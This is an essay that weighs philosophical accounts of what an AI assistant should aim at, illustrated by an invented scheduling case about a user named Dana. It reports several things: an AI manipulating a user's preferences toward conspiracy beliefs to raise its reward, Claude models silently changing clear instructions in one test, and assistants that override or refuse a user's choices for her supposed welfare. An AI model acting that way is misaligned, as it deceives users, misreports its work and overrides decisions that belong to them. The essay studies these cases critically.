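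In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Sobel defended the correction, although he had attacked the fully informed adviser fifteen years earlier. He argued that information gives a person an accurate idea of the options she has preferences about. A taster cleanses her palate between ice creams to judge each flavour as it really is, and she can do this without believing that one flavour is objectively best. Similarly, Dana wanted a call on an evening with no hospital visit, and next Thursday has one. Sobel's argument works well for missing facts but less well for Harsanyi's requirement of a good state of mind, since a tired or angry person may fully understand her options.

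### Sugden's objection

The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden doubt that people have true preferences beneath their mistaken choices. In "Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" (2016), they argue that economists who correct people's choices for error treat each person as a perfectly rational chooser inside a faulty psychological shell. If this were right, removing lapses of attention, memory and self-control would reveal a consistent set of preferences. The three economists find no support in psychology for such an inner chooser.

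A cafeteria customer might pick cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. An economist who wants to correct her has to say which choice is the mistake. But the customer can see both dishes and knows what is in them, and there may be nothing wrong with her reasoning. How much she wants the cake depends on where it is. Better reasoning wouldn't make either dish more appetising, so a flawless reasoner might be influenced by the display too.

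There is plenty of evidence that people form preferences as they go. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people liked a medical treatment better when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the odds were the same. People's preferences also depend on whether an experimenter asks them to choose between options, rate them or price them. Dana may accept a call on Tuesday if the assistant lists Tuesday first, and keep the evening free if it lists Tuesday last. No missing fact explains the difference, so she may have no true preference between the two. This is also a problem for assistance games, because θ stands for a ranking that Dana is supposed to have already.

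But Dana would call forgetting the hospital a mistake as soon as someone reminded her, even if she has no complete and consistent ranking of evenings. So Sugden's objection doesn't rule out a modest version of the view, in which the assistant corrects specific errors that the user would recognise as errors, such as a wrong date, a misread price or a forgotten promise, without trying to work out what an ideal version of the user would want.

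Railton suggested something like this as a first step. We usually have a definite idea of how one new belief would change a person's desires. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he wouldn't want to act on his craving. Railton hoped that a long series of such small changes would lead to A+, but he admitted that this depends on a big assumption, that the order of the changes doesn't affect the result. An assistant can make the small corrections without assuming that.

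The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler offered another modest standard in *Nudge* (2008), their book on steering people's choices without forbidding any options. The steering should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein often compares a good nudge to satellite navigation, which suggests a route to a place the driver has chosen and lets her ignore it. An assistant can apply the standard by asking Dana whether she is better off, without any theory of what she would want under ideal conditions.

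But it matters when Dana makes the judgment. In a 2018 reply to Sugden, Sunstein said that the standard works well if people have clear preferences beforehand, or if they know they have a self-control problem and want help. It works less well if the steering produces the preference. Dana might approve of whichever default the assistant picked, because she might be content with Tuesday calls if it made them her default and just as content with free Tuesdays if it didn't.

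### When the assistant changes what Dana wants

Carroll and colleagues study such cases by letting θ change over time and letting the AI's actions affect how it changes. In one example, an AI can show a man, Bob, conspiracy theories that he will come to believe. Bob rates being shown them at −100 before he believes them and +100 afterwards. An AI that adds up the ratings he gives at each moment gets a total of zero after two rounds and a positive total from the third, so it converts him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise long-run engagement have a similar incentive.

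Bob has been misled, which may be a reason to discount his later ratings. In the following invented case, nobody is misled. Dana's assistant can keep her Tuesdays free for a year or start offering them to clients. If it offers them, she dislikes the first three months, but then she comes to enjoy running a bigger business and stops missing the dinners. In January she rates a month of free Tuesdays at 2 and a month of working Tuesdays at −3. After the change, she would rate a free month at −1 and a working month at 4. If her Tuesdays stay free, her ratings never change. The totals for twelve months depend on which ratings the assistant uses.

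| Ratings used | Tuesdays free | Tuesdays worked | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's ratings in January | 24 | −36 | Free |
| Dana's ratings in each month as it passes | 24 | 27 | Worked |
| Dana's ratings at the end of the year | 24 | 48 | Worked |

The result also depends on how far ahead the assistant plans. Over ten months, the month-by-month totals would be 20 for free Tuesdays and 19 for working, so the assistant would leave her alone. But planning over shorter periods doesn't always help. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts users at first but loses their trust later, so planning over a shorter period gives a system more incentive to use it.

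Their cautious proposal is that an AI should act only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing. January Dana would rate the year of working Tuesdays at −36, so this rule protects her dinners. It would also stop an assistant from helping her make any change that one of her possible selves would object to, and Carroll and colleagues concede that in many settings it would prevent the AI from acting at all.

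Asking which Dana is better informed doesn't settle the matter, because the two would still disagree if both knew every fact. January Dana would know how much she would earn, that her friend would find other company, and that by summer she would be glad of the change. She still wouldn't want it, because she doesn't want to become someone who doesn't miss those dinners. December Dana remembers the dinners clearly, knows what she gave up, and wouldn't go back. Neither has made an error in reasoning, and December Dana's preference isn't adaptive, since free evenings were available to her all along. They disagree because they care about different things. Carroll and colleagues assume in their models that the AI already knows what the person wants and how that will change, and they still find no neat solution.

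A fully informed version of January Dana and a fully informed version of December Dana may give different advice, so Railton's adviser doesn't help here. Harsanyi avoided the difficulty by counting only a person's present informed preferences. His approach gives an answer at any given time, but the answer changes from free Tuesdays in January to working Tuesdays in December. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a more awkward case, in which someone would prefer to be unmarried if she married and to be married if she stayed single.

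Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will shape what people want, and propose limits on how they do it. The system should avoid setting a person's short-term wants and practical goals against her deeper commitments, as when extra work to support a family leaves no time for the family. She should be able to look back and endorse how things went. Her preferences shouldn't shift too far or too fast compared with how they would have developed under a baseline, such as a system that interfered very little. The system shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate, and when it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

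These limits support different choices in Dana's case. In December she endorses the working Tuesdays, and nobody has told her anything false. But the change may exceed the limit on influence, depending on where the designers set that limit and what baseline they compare the change with. Keeping the dinners at first would leave more of her options open, because she can add evening calls later more easily than she can revive a lapsed friendship. Kanwal and Tran don't specify the size of the limits or the baseline, and say that designers can't avoid deciding which changes count as improvements.

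The assistant could also tell Dana in January what it expects to happen and let her choose. That treats her better than changing her without warning, but in December she could fairly ask why her earlier self alone got to decide.

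## The view that assistants should serve people's welfare

January Dana and December Dana disagree about working on Tuesdays, and neither has her facts wrong. A friend who cared about her might ask in which of the two years her life would go better. On the welfare view, an assistant should aim at whatever makes her life go better. Her wants still matter a great deal, because she usually knows what is good for her and people tend to do badly when others run their lives. But she can want something that is bad for her even when she knows all the facts.

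To apply this view, an assistant needs some idea of what makes a life go well. *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) describes three kinds of theory. On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is the one that best fulfils her desires. On objective list theories, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them.

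### Happiness, desires and lists

An assistant guided by hedonism would keep track of how Dana feels. This is hard because the pleasures of quenching a thirst, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy don't feel alike. Parfit thought pleasures are alike in that people want them while having them. So the assistant would learn more by asking Dana whether she wants to be doing what she is doing than by scanning her messages for cheerful words.

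Hedonism also has the awkward implication that an assistant can have a reason to hide what it finds in someone's mail. Suppose a client praises Dana's work to her and mocks it to everyone else. If she never finds out, she feels just as she would if the praise were sincere, so a hedonist can't count the deception as bad for her. If the assistant told her about the mockery, though, it would hurt her, and a hedonist would count that as a reason to hide it.

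Desire theories avoid this, because most people want not to be deceived, which is different from wanting to feel undeceived. But Parfit didn't think every desire counts. Suppose you meet a stranger with a disease that is probably fatal, and you strongly want him to recover. He does, but you never find out. It is hard to believe that his recovery makes your life better. A narrower version, which Parfit called the success theory, counts only desires about one's own life. On this theory, a father in exile who never hears from his children again has a worse life if they do badly because of how he raised them, since he wanted to be a successful parent. But if an avalanche kills one of them, his life is no worse for it. Feinberg could say that the death is bad for the father, because he held that people can acquire a stake in someone else's good.

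On the success theory, an assistant should know what Dana is trying to do with her life and how it is going. If she wants to be a good daughter, missing the hospital visit is bad for her even if her father never mentions it.

Parfit also suggested that when people would be glad of whichever life they got, we could compare how glad they would be. Someone who would be mildly pleased to have gone to a party, but very pleased to have stayed at home with *King Lear*, has a better evening at home. This comparison doesn't favor either Dana, because by her own ratings January Dana prefers a free month by five points and December Dana prefers a working month by five.

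An objective list of what is good and bad for people might settle which year was better for Dana, but only if the items had weights. Parfit's examples of goods include knowledge, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and appreciating true beauty, and his examples of bad things include betrayal, manipulation and the loss of dignity. Most people would also list friendship, so the lapsed friendship counts against working on Tuesdays even if Dana has stopped minding. But most would list achievement too, and the bigger business she has built counts in favor of working.

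The main argument for a list is that some people's informed preferences seem bad for them. Parfit borrowed the philosopher John Rawls's example of a man who could do important mathematics but prefers to spend his life counting blades of grass, knowing exactly what he is giving up. On the success theory, counting grass could be the best life for him. A defender can answer that there are hardly any such people, but Parfit thought this inadequate, because a defender who says this concedes that the theory is wrong about those people.

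Hedonists also have a good argument against lists. They ask whether knowledge or love would be worth anything to someone who took no pleasure in it and didn't care whether it continued. Parfit ended by describing a theory that might combine what is most plausible on each side. On this theory, it is good for people to do worthwhile things while strongly wanting to do them, and either part alone may have little or no value. An assistant that accepted this theory wouldn't expect to improve Dana's life just by filling her week with worthy activities, and it would see little benefit to her in protecting the Tuesday dinners if she had come to dread them.

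### Care and urgency

In *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002), the American philosopher Stephen Darwall proposed that what is good for someone is what one should want for her, for her own sake, insofar as one cares for her. This explains how Dana can have excellent reasons to do something that isn't good for her. If she loses a month's sleep helping a neighbour whose house has burned down, she may be doing what she ought to do, but a friend thinking only of Dana would want her to rest. Darwall's account also covers someone so depressed that she wants nothing for herself, because her friends can still see what would be good for her.

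An assistant can use this test without having feelings, since it only has to ask what a caring person should want for Dana. But the test relies heavily on the word "should", because many devoted parents want the wrong things for their children. To explain why those things are wrong, we have to return to Parfit's theories.

Darwall also distinguished care from respect, which means giving weight to a person's own will even when she chooses badly. Parents can overrule a toddler who won't eat vegetables. If they still overrule him when he is forty, they may care about him just as much, but they aren't respecting him.

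T. M. Scanlon, another American philosopher, argued in "Preference and Urgency" (1975) that how strongly a person wants something doesn't settle how strong a claim they have on other people's help. He imagined a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man wants the monument more than the food, but other people have a stronger reason to help him eat than to help him build. Scanlon called the need for food more urgent. He thought people with very different tastes could accept a shared standard of urgency, but had no reason to accept a standard that favored whoever wanted things most.

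In the hard version of Dana's case, the client may be desperate for his Thursday slot while her father says he'll be fine alone. If the assistant compared the strength of their wishes, it would favour the client. If it compared urgency, meaning what each of them stands to lose, it would probably favour her father, because hearing bad news alone in a hospital is likely worse than waiting a week for a call.

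However, Scanlon's argument is about what people can ask of one another, so it doesn't require Dana to rank her own aims by urgency. The man with the monument is free to skip his own dinner, and the argument wouldn't support an assistant that refused to order him stone until he had eaten.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

The AI company Anthropic includes a concern for welfare in the document it uses to train its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five things Claude should attend to when someone gives it a task. Its examples mostly involve a programmer who wants a bug fixed.

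- Immediate desires are the outcomes the person is asking for, read "neither too literally nor too liberally".
- Final goals are the reasons behind the request. The programmer presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though it needn't fix them.
- Background desiderata are standards she takes for granted, such as keeping to the programming language she is already using.
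- Autonomy is her right to make decisions about her own life and work. Claude can object to the way she wants the bug fixed, but should then try to fix it that way.
- Wellbeing includes her long-term flourishing. If she says her boss will fire her unless the code works, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it.

Dana's assistant could do much of its work using the items that come before wellbeing on this list. The clash between her visit and her call on Thursday is like another bug in the program. The assistant should point it out, but it shouldn't cancel either one on its own.

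Anthropic also doesn't want Claude to make people depend on it when that is bad for them. Claude can accept reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can write it for her, but it should respond differently if she has said she wants to improve. Claude can give someone emotional support while showing that it cares about them having other people to turn to. What someone would endorse on reflection is close to an informed preference, so Anthropic relies on something like informed preferences even where its aim is welfare.

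Askell and Carlsmith, the two lead authors, leave a great deal to the model's judgment. They don't define wellbeing, choose between theories of it, or rank the five considerations. They want Claude to draw on what people have learned about being a good presence in someone's life: that flattery and encouraging isolation do damage, that moralising is disrespectful, and that honesty and support for someone's growth show real care. Claude should give long-term flourishing "appropriate weight" without being paternalistic, and it has to work out what that means when Dana asks for a sixth call at the end of an exhausting month. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer judgment to rules because rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. They accept that this makes Claude less predictable and harder to evaluate.

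Anthropic considers it a fault for Claude to deliver a watered-down version of a task without telling the user why. But in AlShikh's test, the Claude models silently changed clear instructions far more often than the other models did. AlShikh didn't establish that concern for anyone's welfare caused this, but a model that judges for itself what people need has more opportunities to depart from what they asked for.

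### Two proposals for measuring wellbeing

A company that trains an assistant to care about people also needs to check whether the assistant benefits them. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual method can't show this because it relies on people's ratings of single replies. In the paper's example, a user keeps asking an assistant about ambiguous signals from someone they are attracted to. The answer "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may be harmless on the first evening. Repeated for weeks, it can keep the user from facing the truth, even though each reply would still get a good rating.

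They want every provider to offer at least one opt-in mode that it trains and tests for long-term wellbeing. The provider would contact willing users days or weeks later and ask whether they regretted a decision or had made progress towards their goals. Studies could also use established questionnaires. The Satisfaction with Life Scale asks people to judge their lives as a whole, and the PERMA Profiler asks about positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment.

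Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to turn such results into training, at very different costs:

1. The cheapest is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as inviting the user to consider someone else's point of view. Researchers would first have to check that these features lead to better outcomes.
2. A more expensive method is to train a separate model to forecast how a conversation will turn out, and to reward replies that improve the forecast. If the estimated chance that the user will be glad of the outcome rises from 40% to 55% after a reply, the reply earns 0.15. In this simple version, the rewards for a whole conversation add up to the last forecast minus the first, so the assistant can't earn more by alternately worrying someone and reassuring her.
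3. The most expensive is to compare whole conversations by how people felt about the results much later.

The forecasting method shows which replies helped, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a good outcome.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want developers to pursue human flourishing as well as prevent harm. The group includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They add perfectionism to Parfit's three kinds of theory. Perfectionists hold that people live well by developing human capacities such as courage and practical wisdom. Laukkonen and colleagues don't choose one of the four kinds, because they think flourishing depends on how the elements from all of them interact.

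They would test how well a model reasons about values, for instance by grading its reasoning against experts' criteria instead of looking for one correct answer. They would also follow its users over long periods, recording changes in mood, loneliness, autonomy, skill and resilience. Because that takes so long, they also suggest quicker measures, such as whether someone feels more competent and more connected to others right after using the assistant. Another is "scaffolded success", in which the assistant helps a person finish a task and learn to do it alone next time. This measure would suit a student better than Dana, who wants her calls booked and doesn't want to learn how to manage a calendar. Under Anthropic's standard, she could leave the job to her assistant permanently.

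Both groups answer the charge of paternalism mainly by appealing to consent. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose between a concierge that does as they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, and a coach that challenges them. When the model pushes back, it should briefly explain why, citing the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user can overrule it or leave the mode. They concede that companies can still steer people through defaults and labels, and want someone to audit those too. Laukkonen and colleagues compare a good assistant to a lawyer or doctor, whose clients want expert judgment but keep the final choice. They distinguish guidance a person has agreed to from goals someone else imposes. But they leave open when an AI may resist a person's stated wishes for the sake of their long-term flourishing.

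This is a good answer for people who have asked for a coach, because they have agreed to be challenged. It doesn't help much with Dana. Anderson and colleagues intend their coaching mode for personal matters and think immediate preference is a reasonable target for productivity tasks. Booking six calls looks like a productivity task until the assistant finds the message to her father, so she would have had no reason to choose a coach for it.

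### Choosing the measure

The disagreement among theories may matter less in practice than in philosophy. The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* argues that people have always managed to flourish without settling what flourishing is, and that they agree on many of its ingredients, including supportive relationships, meaningful work, a sense of growth and positive emotions. This agreement is enough to condemn an assistant that isolates its users or keeps them up all night, but it is less useful when the ingredients compete, as Dana's work and friendships do.

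A company also takes sides between the theories when it picks a questionnaire. The Happier Lives Institute argues that if wellbeing consists in life satisfaction, it also consists in satisfying the global preferences that Parfit proposed counting. If so, training an assistant to raise scores on the Satisfaction with Life Scale favours a desire theory, whereas training it to improve people's moods favours hedonism. The PERMA Profiler is closer to an objective list, although people fill it in themselves. Working on Tuesdays might raise Dana's score for accomplishment and lower her score for relationships, and the company would have to decide how to combine the two scores.

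The measures are also noisy. Suppose people rate their lives from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a new version of an assistant raises the average by 0.1. A company would need about 6,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. A company with hundreds of millions of users could find that many, but it would learn only the average effect. Dana's own rating wouldn't show whether last Thursday's call was good for her, because a bad night's sleep could easily move it by more than the call did.

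To learn more about Dana in particular, the company would have to ask her about her sleep, her friendships and her regrets, and then store the answers. Anderson and colleagues agree that measurement is difficult and want it to be voluntary, minimal and protective of privacy. They add that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which also shape people's lives, and that nobody audits the results. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks today's products are neutral, but someone who just wants an assistant to do as she asks could object both to measuring her welfare and to optimising for her engagement.

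The company also has money at stake, and if several questionnaires are available, it can choose the one on which its product does best. Anderson and colleagues want providers to disclose what each mode optimises for and to repeat the same tests after every major update. Laukkonen and colleagues would spread the decision among many institutions and communities. They cite a project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 members of the public to draft principles for a model. The model trained on those principles showed less social bias and did equally well on standard benchmarks. Public drafting can give a company's rules more legitimacy, but the people who draft them know no more than Anthropic does about how much Dana values her Tuesday dinners.

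### Letting people define their own welfare

The American philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius (2012) reply to this difficulty in *Normative Foundations for Well-Being Policy*. They argue that government policy should promote what people themselves see as good for them, such as pleasure for people who think pleasure is what matters, or excellence for people who agree with Aristotle. They call this pragmatic subjectivism. It is a rule for those who act on other people's behalf, and because they base it on respect for persons, they don't have to claim that valuing something makes it good for you.

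The rule applies to what Haybron and Tiberius call personal welfare values, the values a person sees as bearing on her own wellbeing, and not to mere preferences. Late on a Sunday, worried about money, Dana may prefer six calls to five. If someone asked her what makes her life go well, she might talk about her father and her friends, and describe the business as a way to pay for the rest. Haybron and Tiberius admit that there is no canonical way to find out what people value, and that sometimes there will be no definite answer. An assistant can find out more easily than a government can, since it has only one person to ask.

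This is close to the informed-preference view, because both use a person's own outlook to correct her passing wants. But Dana already has her welfare values, so nobody has to imagine what she would want if she were perfectly informed. Welfare values also cover less than informed preferences do. Suppose Dana thinks she ought to visit her father but doesn't believe it will make her life better. Her informed preference would still be to go, but her welfare values give the assistant no reason to protect the visit.

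The rule also gives up part of what made the welfare view distinctive. If the man who counts grass sincerely believes that counting makes his life go well, an assistant should help him do it. If Dana's values change between January and December, the assistant has to follow the values she holds at the time. Haybron and Tiberius can accept this because they never promised to say which life is really better. Theirs is the most defensible form of the view for an assistant that acts for one adult, but respect for the person supports it more than any theory of welfare does.

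### Dana's week

In the easy version, the assistant books the calls for Monday, Wednesday and Friday, two an evening, and tells Dana why. On the preference view, it would spread them out only if something suggested she would like that. On the welfare view, it is enough that people generally need rest and that spreading out the calls has no downside for her. If she would rather get three over with on Monday, she can say so.

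In the hard version, the assistant again books five calls and asks about the sixth, telling her anything that affects the stakes, such as when her father expects his results. If she can't answer in time, it keeps Thursday free, because close relationships matter on nearly every account of a good life and one delayed call rarely does. It would keep Thursday free even if she had often put her father off when a client pressed her, unless there was reason to think those choices had been good for her. But if she needed the fee to pay her rent, her own welfare might favour the call. The assistant would then have to consider more than her welfare to give her father's needs any weight of their own. Anthropic asks Claude to give that kind of weight to the needs of people it isn't working for.

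If Dana reads the reminder and still wants the call, an assistant that served only her welfare would refuse to book it if it was confident enough that she was wrong. One that followed Anthropic's constitution could tell her it disagreed but would book the call, because how she spends Thursday evening is her decision. It might also offer to help her find someone else to go with her father.

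## The view that assistants should protect and widen what people are able to do and be

On the capability view, an assistant should protect and widen what its user has a real opportunity to do and be, and leave her to choose among those opportunities. Dana, for example, can currently either talk to the client or visit her father on Thursday evening. If her assistant found out that the client could also talk at noon, she could do both. The idea comes from the Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who thought other economists measured the wrong things when they judged how well people live.

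### Sen's case against satisfaction and resources

Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, tested several measures of advantage on the case of a disabled man who gets half as much satisfaction from any given income as another man does. A planner who wanted the greatest total satisfaction would give the disabled man less money, because the other man gets more out of it. If satisfaction rose with the square root of income, the planner would split $100 into $20 for the disabled man and $80 for the other. A planner who wanted equal satisfaction would give the disabled man more if he was unhappy, but nothing extra if he had a cheerful temperament.

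Rawls proposed comparing people by their primary goods, meaning rights, income and other things that any rational person would want. On that measure, a disabled man has no claim to more income than anyone else, although he needs more to live as they do. Sen accused Rawls of a kind of fetishism for treating goods as advantages in themselves and ignoring that some people can do less with them than others.

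Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, compares two poor people. One earns more and eats more than the other, but is worse nourished because of a parasite and a faster metabolism. Free hours in a calendar are a resource in the same sense as food. Two people may each have three free evenings next week, but one may be too tired to leave the house.

Satisfaction is a poor measure when people have got used to having little. Sen describes someone who is poor, overworked and ill, but content because of religion, propaganda or social pressure. She may get everything she wants because she doesn't dare to want much. Philosophers call preferences like hers adaptive. Jon Elster named his book about them, *Sour Grapes* (1983), after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

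On Sen's account, Dana may have stopped hoping for a free evening after ten years without one, but still value it. But people also adjust sensibly to what they can have, and someone who gave up the piano to raise a family isn't necessarily deceiving herself. Elster distinguished people who deliberately change their aims from people whose wants shrink without their noticing. An assistant can rarely tell which has happened, but it can find out whether Dana could take an evening off, tell her if she could, and see what she does.

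### Functionings, capabilities and agency

Sen's alternative starts from functionings, the things a person does or is, such as being well nourished or keeping up a friendship. A capability is a person's real opportunity to achieve a functioning. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, explain the difference with a standard example. Someone fasting and someone starving both go without food, but only the person fasting could eat.

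Whether a resource gives someone a capability depends on what Ratti and Graves call conversion factors, which may be personal, social or environmental. A bicycle extends what people can do in the Netherlands, where there are cycle paths, but is little use in a desert. To turn a free Tuesday into dinner with her friend, Dana needs some energy, and her friend must also be free. An assistant that only kept the evening blank would protect a resource, her free time, but wouldn't ensure that she was able to have the dinner.

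In his Dewey Lectures, published in 1985 as *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, Sen also distinguished a person's wellbeing, which is how well her own life goes, from her agency. Agency covers her pursuit of whatever goals she has reason to value, including goals that do her no good.

If Dana expects the hospital visit to exhaust and upset her but wants to go because her father needs her, going may lower her wellbeing while serving her agency. Under Haybron and Tiberius's rule, the assistant had no reason to protect a visit that Dana didn't think would make her life better. Sen's distinction gives it one, because a person's interests include being able to act on such goals.

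The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum went further than Sen and listed ten central capabilities that every government should secure for its citizens up to some threshold. Three of them bear directly on Dana's week:

- Practical reason is being able to form her own idea of a good life and to think critically about how to plan for it.
- Affiliation is being able to live with other people and show concern for them, and to be treated as someone of equal worth.
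- Play is being able to laugh and enjoy recreation.

Dana needs time for all three, though time isn't on the list. Nussbaum gave practical reason and affiliation a special role because she thought they should shape how people exercise the other capabilities. An assistant that arranged a perfect week for Dana without consulting her would help her friendships but leave her with less say in planning her own life.

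### London and Heidari's model

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turned these ideas into a formal model of what it takes for an AI system to help someone. Alex London is a philosopher and Hoda Heidari a computer scientist, both at Carnegie Mellon University. Their model, which extends Sen's own notation, has the following parts:

- Resources, x, are the goods, money and information a person can get hold of.
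- Personal characteristics, c, are the traits and skills that let her use them, such as good eyesight or knowing how to read.
- Social conditions, s, include infrastructure and social norms.
- A pattern of use, f, is one way of putting the resources to use.
- The result is a combination of functionings, b = f(x; s, c).
- Her freedom, Q, is the set of all the combinations she could reach by choosing different resources and patterns of use.

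London and Heidari then identify two groups of combinations within Q. Q* contains those that keep her above a minimum level of every basic capability, and they suggest using Nussbaum's list of basic capabilities. M contains the best combinations by her own considered values. A combination belongs to M if no other reachable one is at least as good for all of her goals and better for at least one. Because they score each goal separately, M can contain several combinations that she can't rank against one another.

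They set two necessary conditions for an AI system's effect on a person to be morally permissible. The system must leave her at least one combination in Q*. For every combination in M, it must also leave her able to reach something at least as good for every one of her goals. Meeting both conditions may not be sufficient. The conditions apply to anyone the system affects, so they protect Dana's father as well as Dana.

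A system can meet these conditions without helping the person. London and Heidari say it provides a meaningful benefit if it does either of two things. It can improve her access to basic capabilities, especially by lifting her above a minimum she couldn't reach before. Or it can improve the best combinations of things she can do and be, by adding one that she values more without taking away anything as good. A smart speaker that plays music on command does neither for most people, although it lets them do something new.

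### Three functionings

Take the hard version of Dana's case and look only at how many calls she makes, whether she keeps her promise to her father, and whether she has dinner with her friend. Suppose she values all three and can't reverse the assistant's decision to accept or refuse a call. At the start, her two best combinations are to make six calls and have the dinner but break her promise, or to make five calls, have the dinner and keep her promise.

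| What the assistant does | Dana's best remaining combinations |
|---|---|
| Books five calls on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and asks about the sixth | Six calls, promise broken, dinner held; or five calls, promise kept, dinner held |
| Books all six, including Thursday | Six calls, promise broken, dinner held |
| Books five and turns the Thursday client down | Five calls, promise kept, dinner held |
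| Books five, some of them during Tuesday's dinner, and asks about the sixth | Six calls, promise broken, dinner missed; or five calls, promise kept, dinner missed |
| Books five and finds that the Thursday client can talk at noon | Six calls, promise kept, dinner held |

Turning the client down fails London and Heidari's conditions, as booking him does. Either way, the assistant removes a combination Dana might have chosen and leaves her no other that is as good for every goal. Using Tuesday evening is worse, because she loses the dinner and gains nothing. Asking is permissible because it leaves her both original options. Finding the noon slot helps her most, because the new combination is better than both old ones.

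If Dana doesn't answer in time, the assistant can ask the client for a provisional booking that she may cancel. If he refuses, the conditions don't help it choose, because neither of her best combinations is better than the other. The assistant then has to go back to the evidence about what she wants, and her promise is a good reason to keep Thursday free.

The example also shows why counting options is a mistake. Suppose one assistant books the Thursday call and lets Dana arrange the other five clients among the nine slots on Monday, Wednesday and Friday. She has 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5, or 15,120, possible timetables, but she breaks her promise in all of them. Another assistant fixes those five calls itself and lets her choose between no call on Thursday and a call at any of three times. She has only four timetables, but they include both of the combinations worth having. London and Heidari hold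 that an option adds to her real freedom only if it matters for her basic capabilities or her life plans, in reply to philosophers who think any extra option makes a person freer.

They are less helpful about how an assistant would find out Dana's considered values. They warn that other people's estimates of such values are often wrong, and they don't intend the model to run as software. It works better as a set of questions for an assistant's designers.

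### How helping goes wrong

London and Heidari use the same model to describe several ways in which an AI system, or the people behind it, can wrong someone. They allow that overriding a person for her own good is sometimes justified. In their example, two friends are talking on a subway platform when one, distracted, jumps onto the wrong train and the other drags him off. This is justified because the second friend knows where the first wants to go, the first has missed a relevant fact, there is no time to tell him, and grabbing his hand harms him less than taking the wrong train would.

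An intervention that fails any of these tests is unjustified paternalism. Turning the client down without telling Dana would fail if the assistant could have messaged her about the hospital, because there was time to let her decide. It would also fail if she remembered the visit and had chosen the call anyway.

A company would coerce Dana if it threatened to lock her out of her calendar unless she let it read her medical messages. Deception works by controlling what she knows, so her assistant would deceive her if it hid the client's offer to talk at noon. If the company hid the offer to earn a fee from an evening video call, it would also be exploiting her by steering her for its own gain.

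London and Heidari treat all of these as forms of domination, in which someone has enough power over a person's circumstances or information to get her to do what they want, whatever she values. A company that used its assistants to spread its founder's political views would be dominating its users even if it earned nothing from doing so. A company that kept all its users' evenings free because it sincerely believed in rest could also dominate them. A company's intentions therefore matter less than whether a user like Dana ends up living by its goals or her own.

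### Training assistants to empower people

Some machine-learning researchers have tried to train assistants to give people more control without working out what those people want. They measure control by empowerment, which the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005. Empowerment is the amount of information that someone's actions carry about what happens later. Suppose Dana is equally likely to say yes or no to a call on Thursday. If the assistant does as she says, her answer determines which of two ways her week goes, and her empowerment is 1 bit. If the assistant books the call whatever she says, her empowerment is 0.

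Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed training assistants to increase a person's empowerment instead of inferring her goal, which is hard when there are many possible goals. They estimated empowerment by simulating random actions and seeing how widely the results varied. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, found a way to train such assistants in more complicated settings. They measure effective empowerment, which is based on the influence a person has through her actual behavior, not the greatest influence she could have. The assistant learns to act so that the total over time is high, giving less weight to later moments.

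Myers and colleagues tested their assistant in Overcooked, a computer game in which two players cook together. Its partner in every test was a program trained on human play, not a real person. The assistant scored higher than the alternatives in all three kitchens. In the most cramped one, it scored 91.3, compared with 69.3 for an assistant that moved at random, 39.2 for one that tried to infer its partner's goals, and 5.1 for Du and colleagues' method. It had learned, for example, to wait until its partner put an onion in an empty pot and then add another to the same pot.

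They also proved that high effective empowerment guarantees a person some minimum average success in reaching her goals, if the assistant looks far enough ahead. The proof assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen, which isn't true of Dana's goals. A random choice among 16 tunes for waiting clients to hear would be worth 4 bits, four times as much as an even choice between her client and her father. If she would keep her promise 95 times out of 100, leaving that decision to her would be worth only about 0.29 bits. Empowerment therefore has the same problem as counting options, and also undervalues important choices that are easy to predict.

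Myers and colleagues acknowledge another risk, which is that an assistant meant to preserve people's choices could discourage a couple from having a child because they would then have fewer choices of where to go on holiday. London and Heidari's model avoids this because it lets a person give up many options for one she values more.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. These models often write too much and misjudge what the programmer is trying to do. Ellis and colleagues took finished programs, cut each one off at a random point, and had a language model estimate how predictable the next stretch of code was. They then trained the assistant to write only as far as the code stayed predictable, leaving the programmer to make the decisions that could go several ways.

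They used two kinds of test:

- With another language model playing the programmer, the assistant raised the rate of correct solutions by an average of 192% compared with an assistant trained by ordinary imitation.
- In a study of 18 people, 78% preferred it to an untrained model that could write only short suggestions. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other model's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted.

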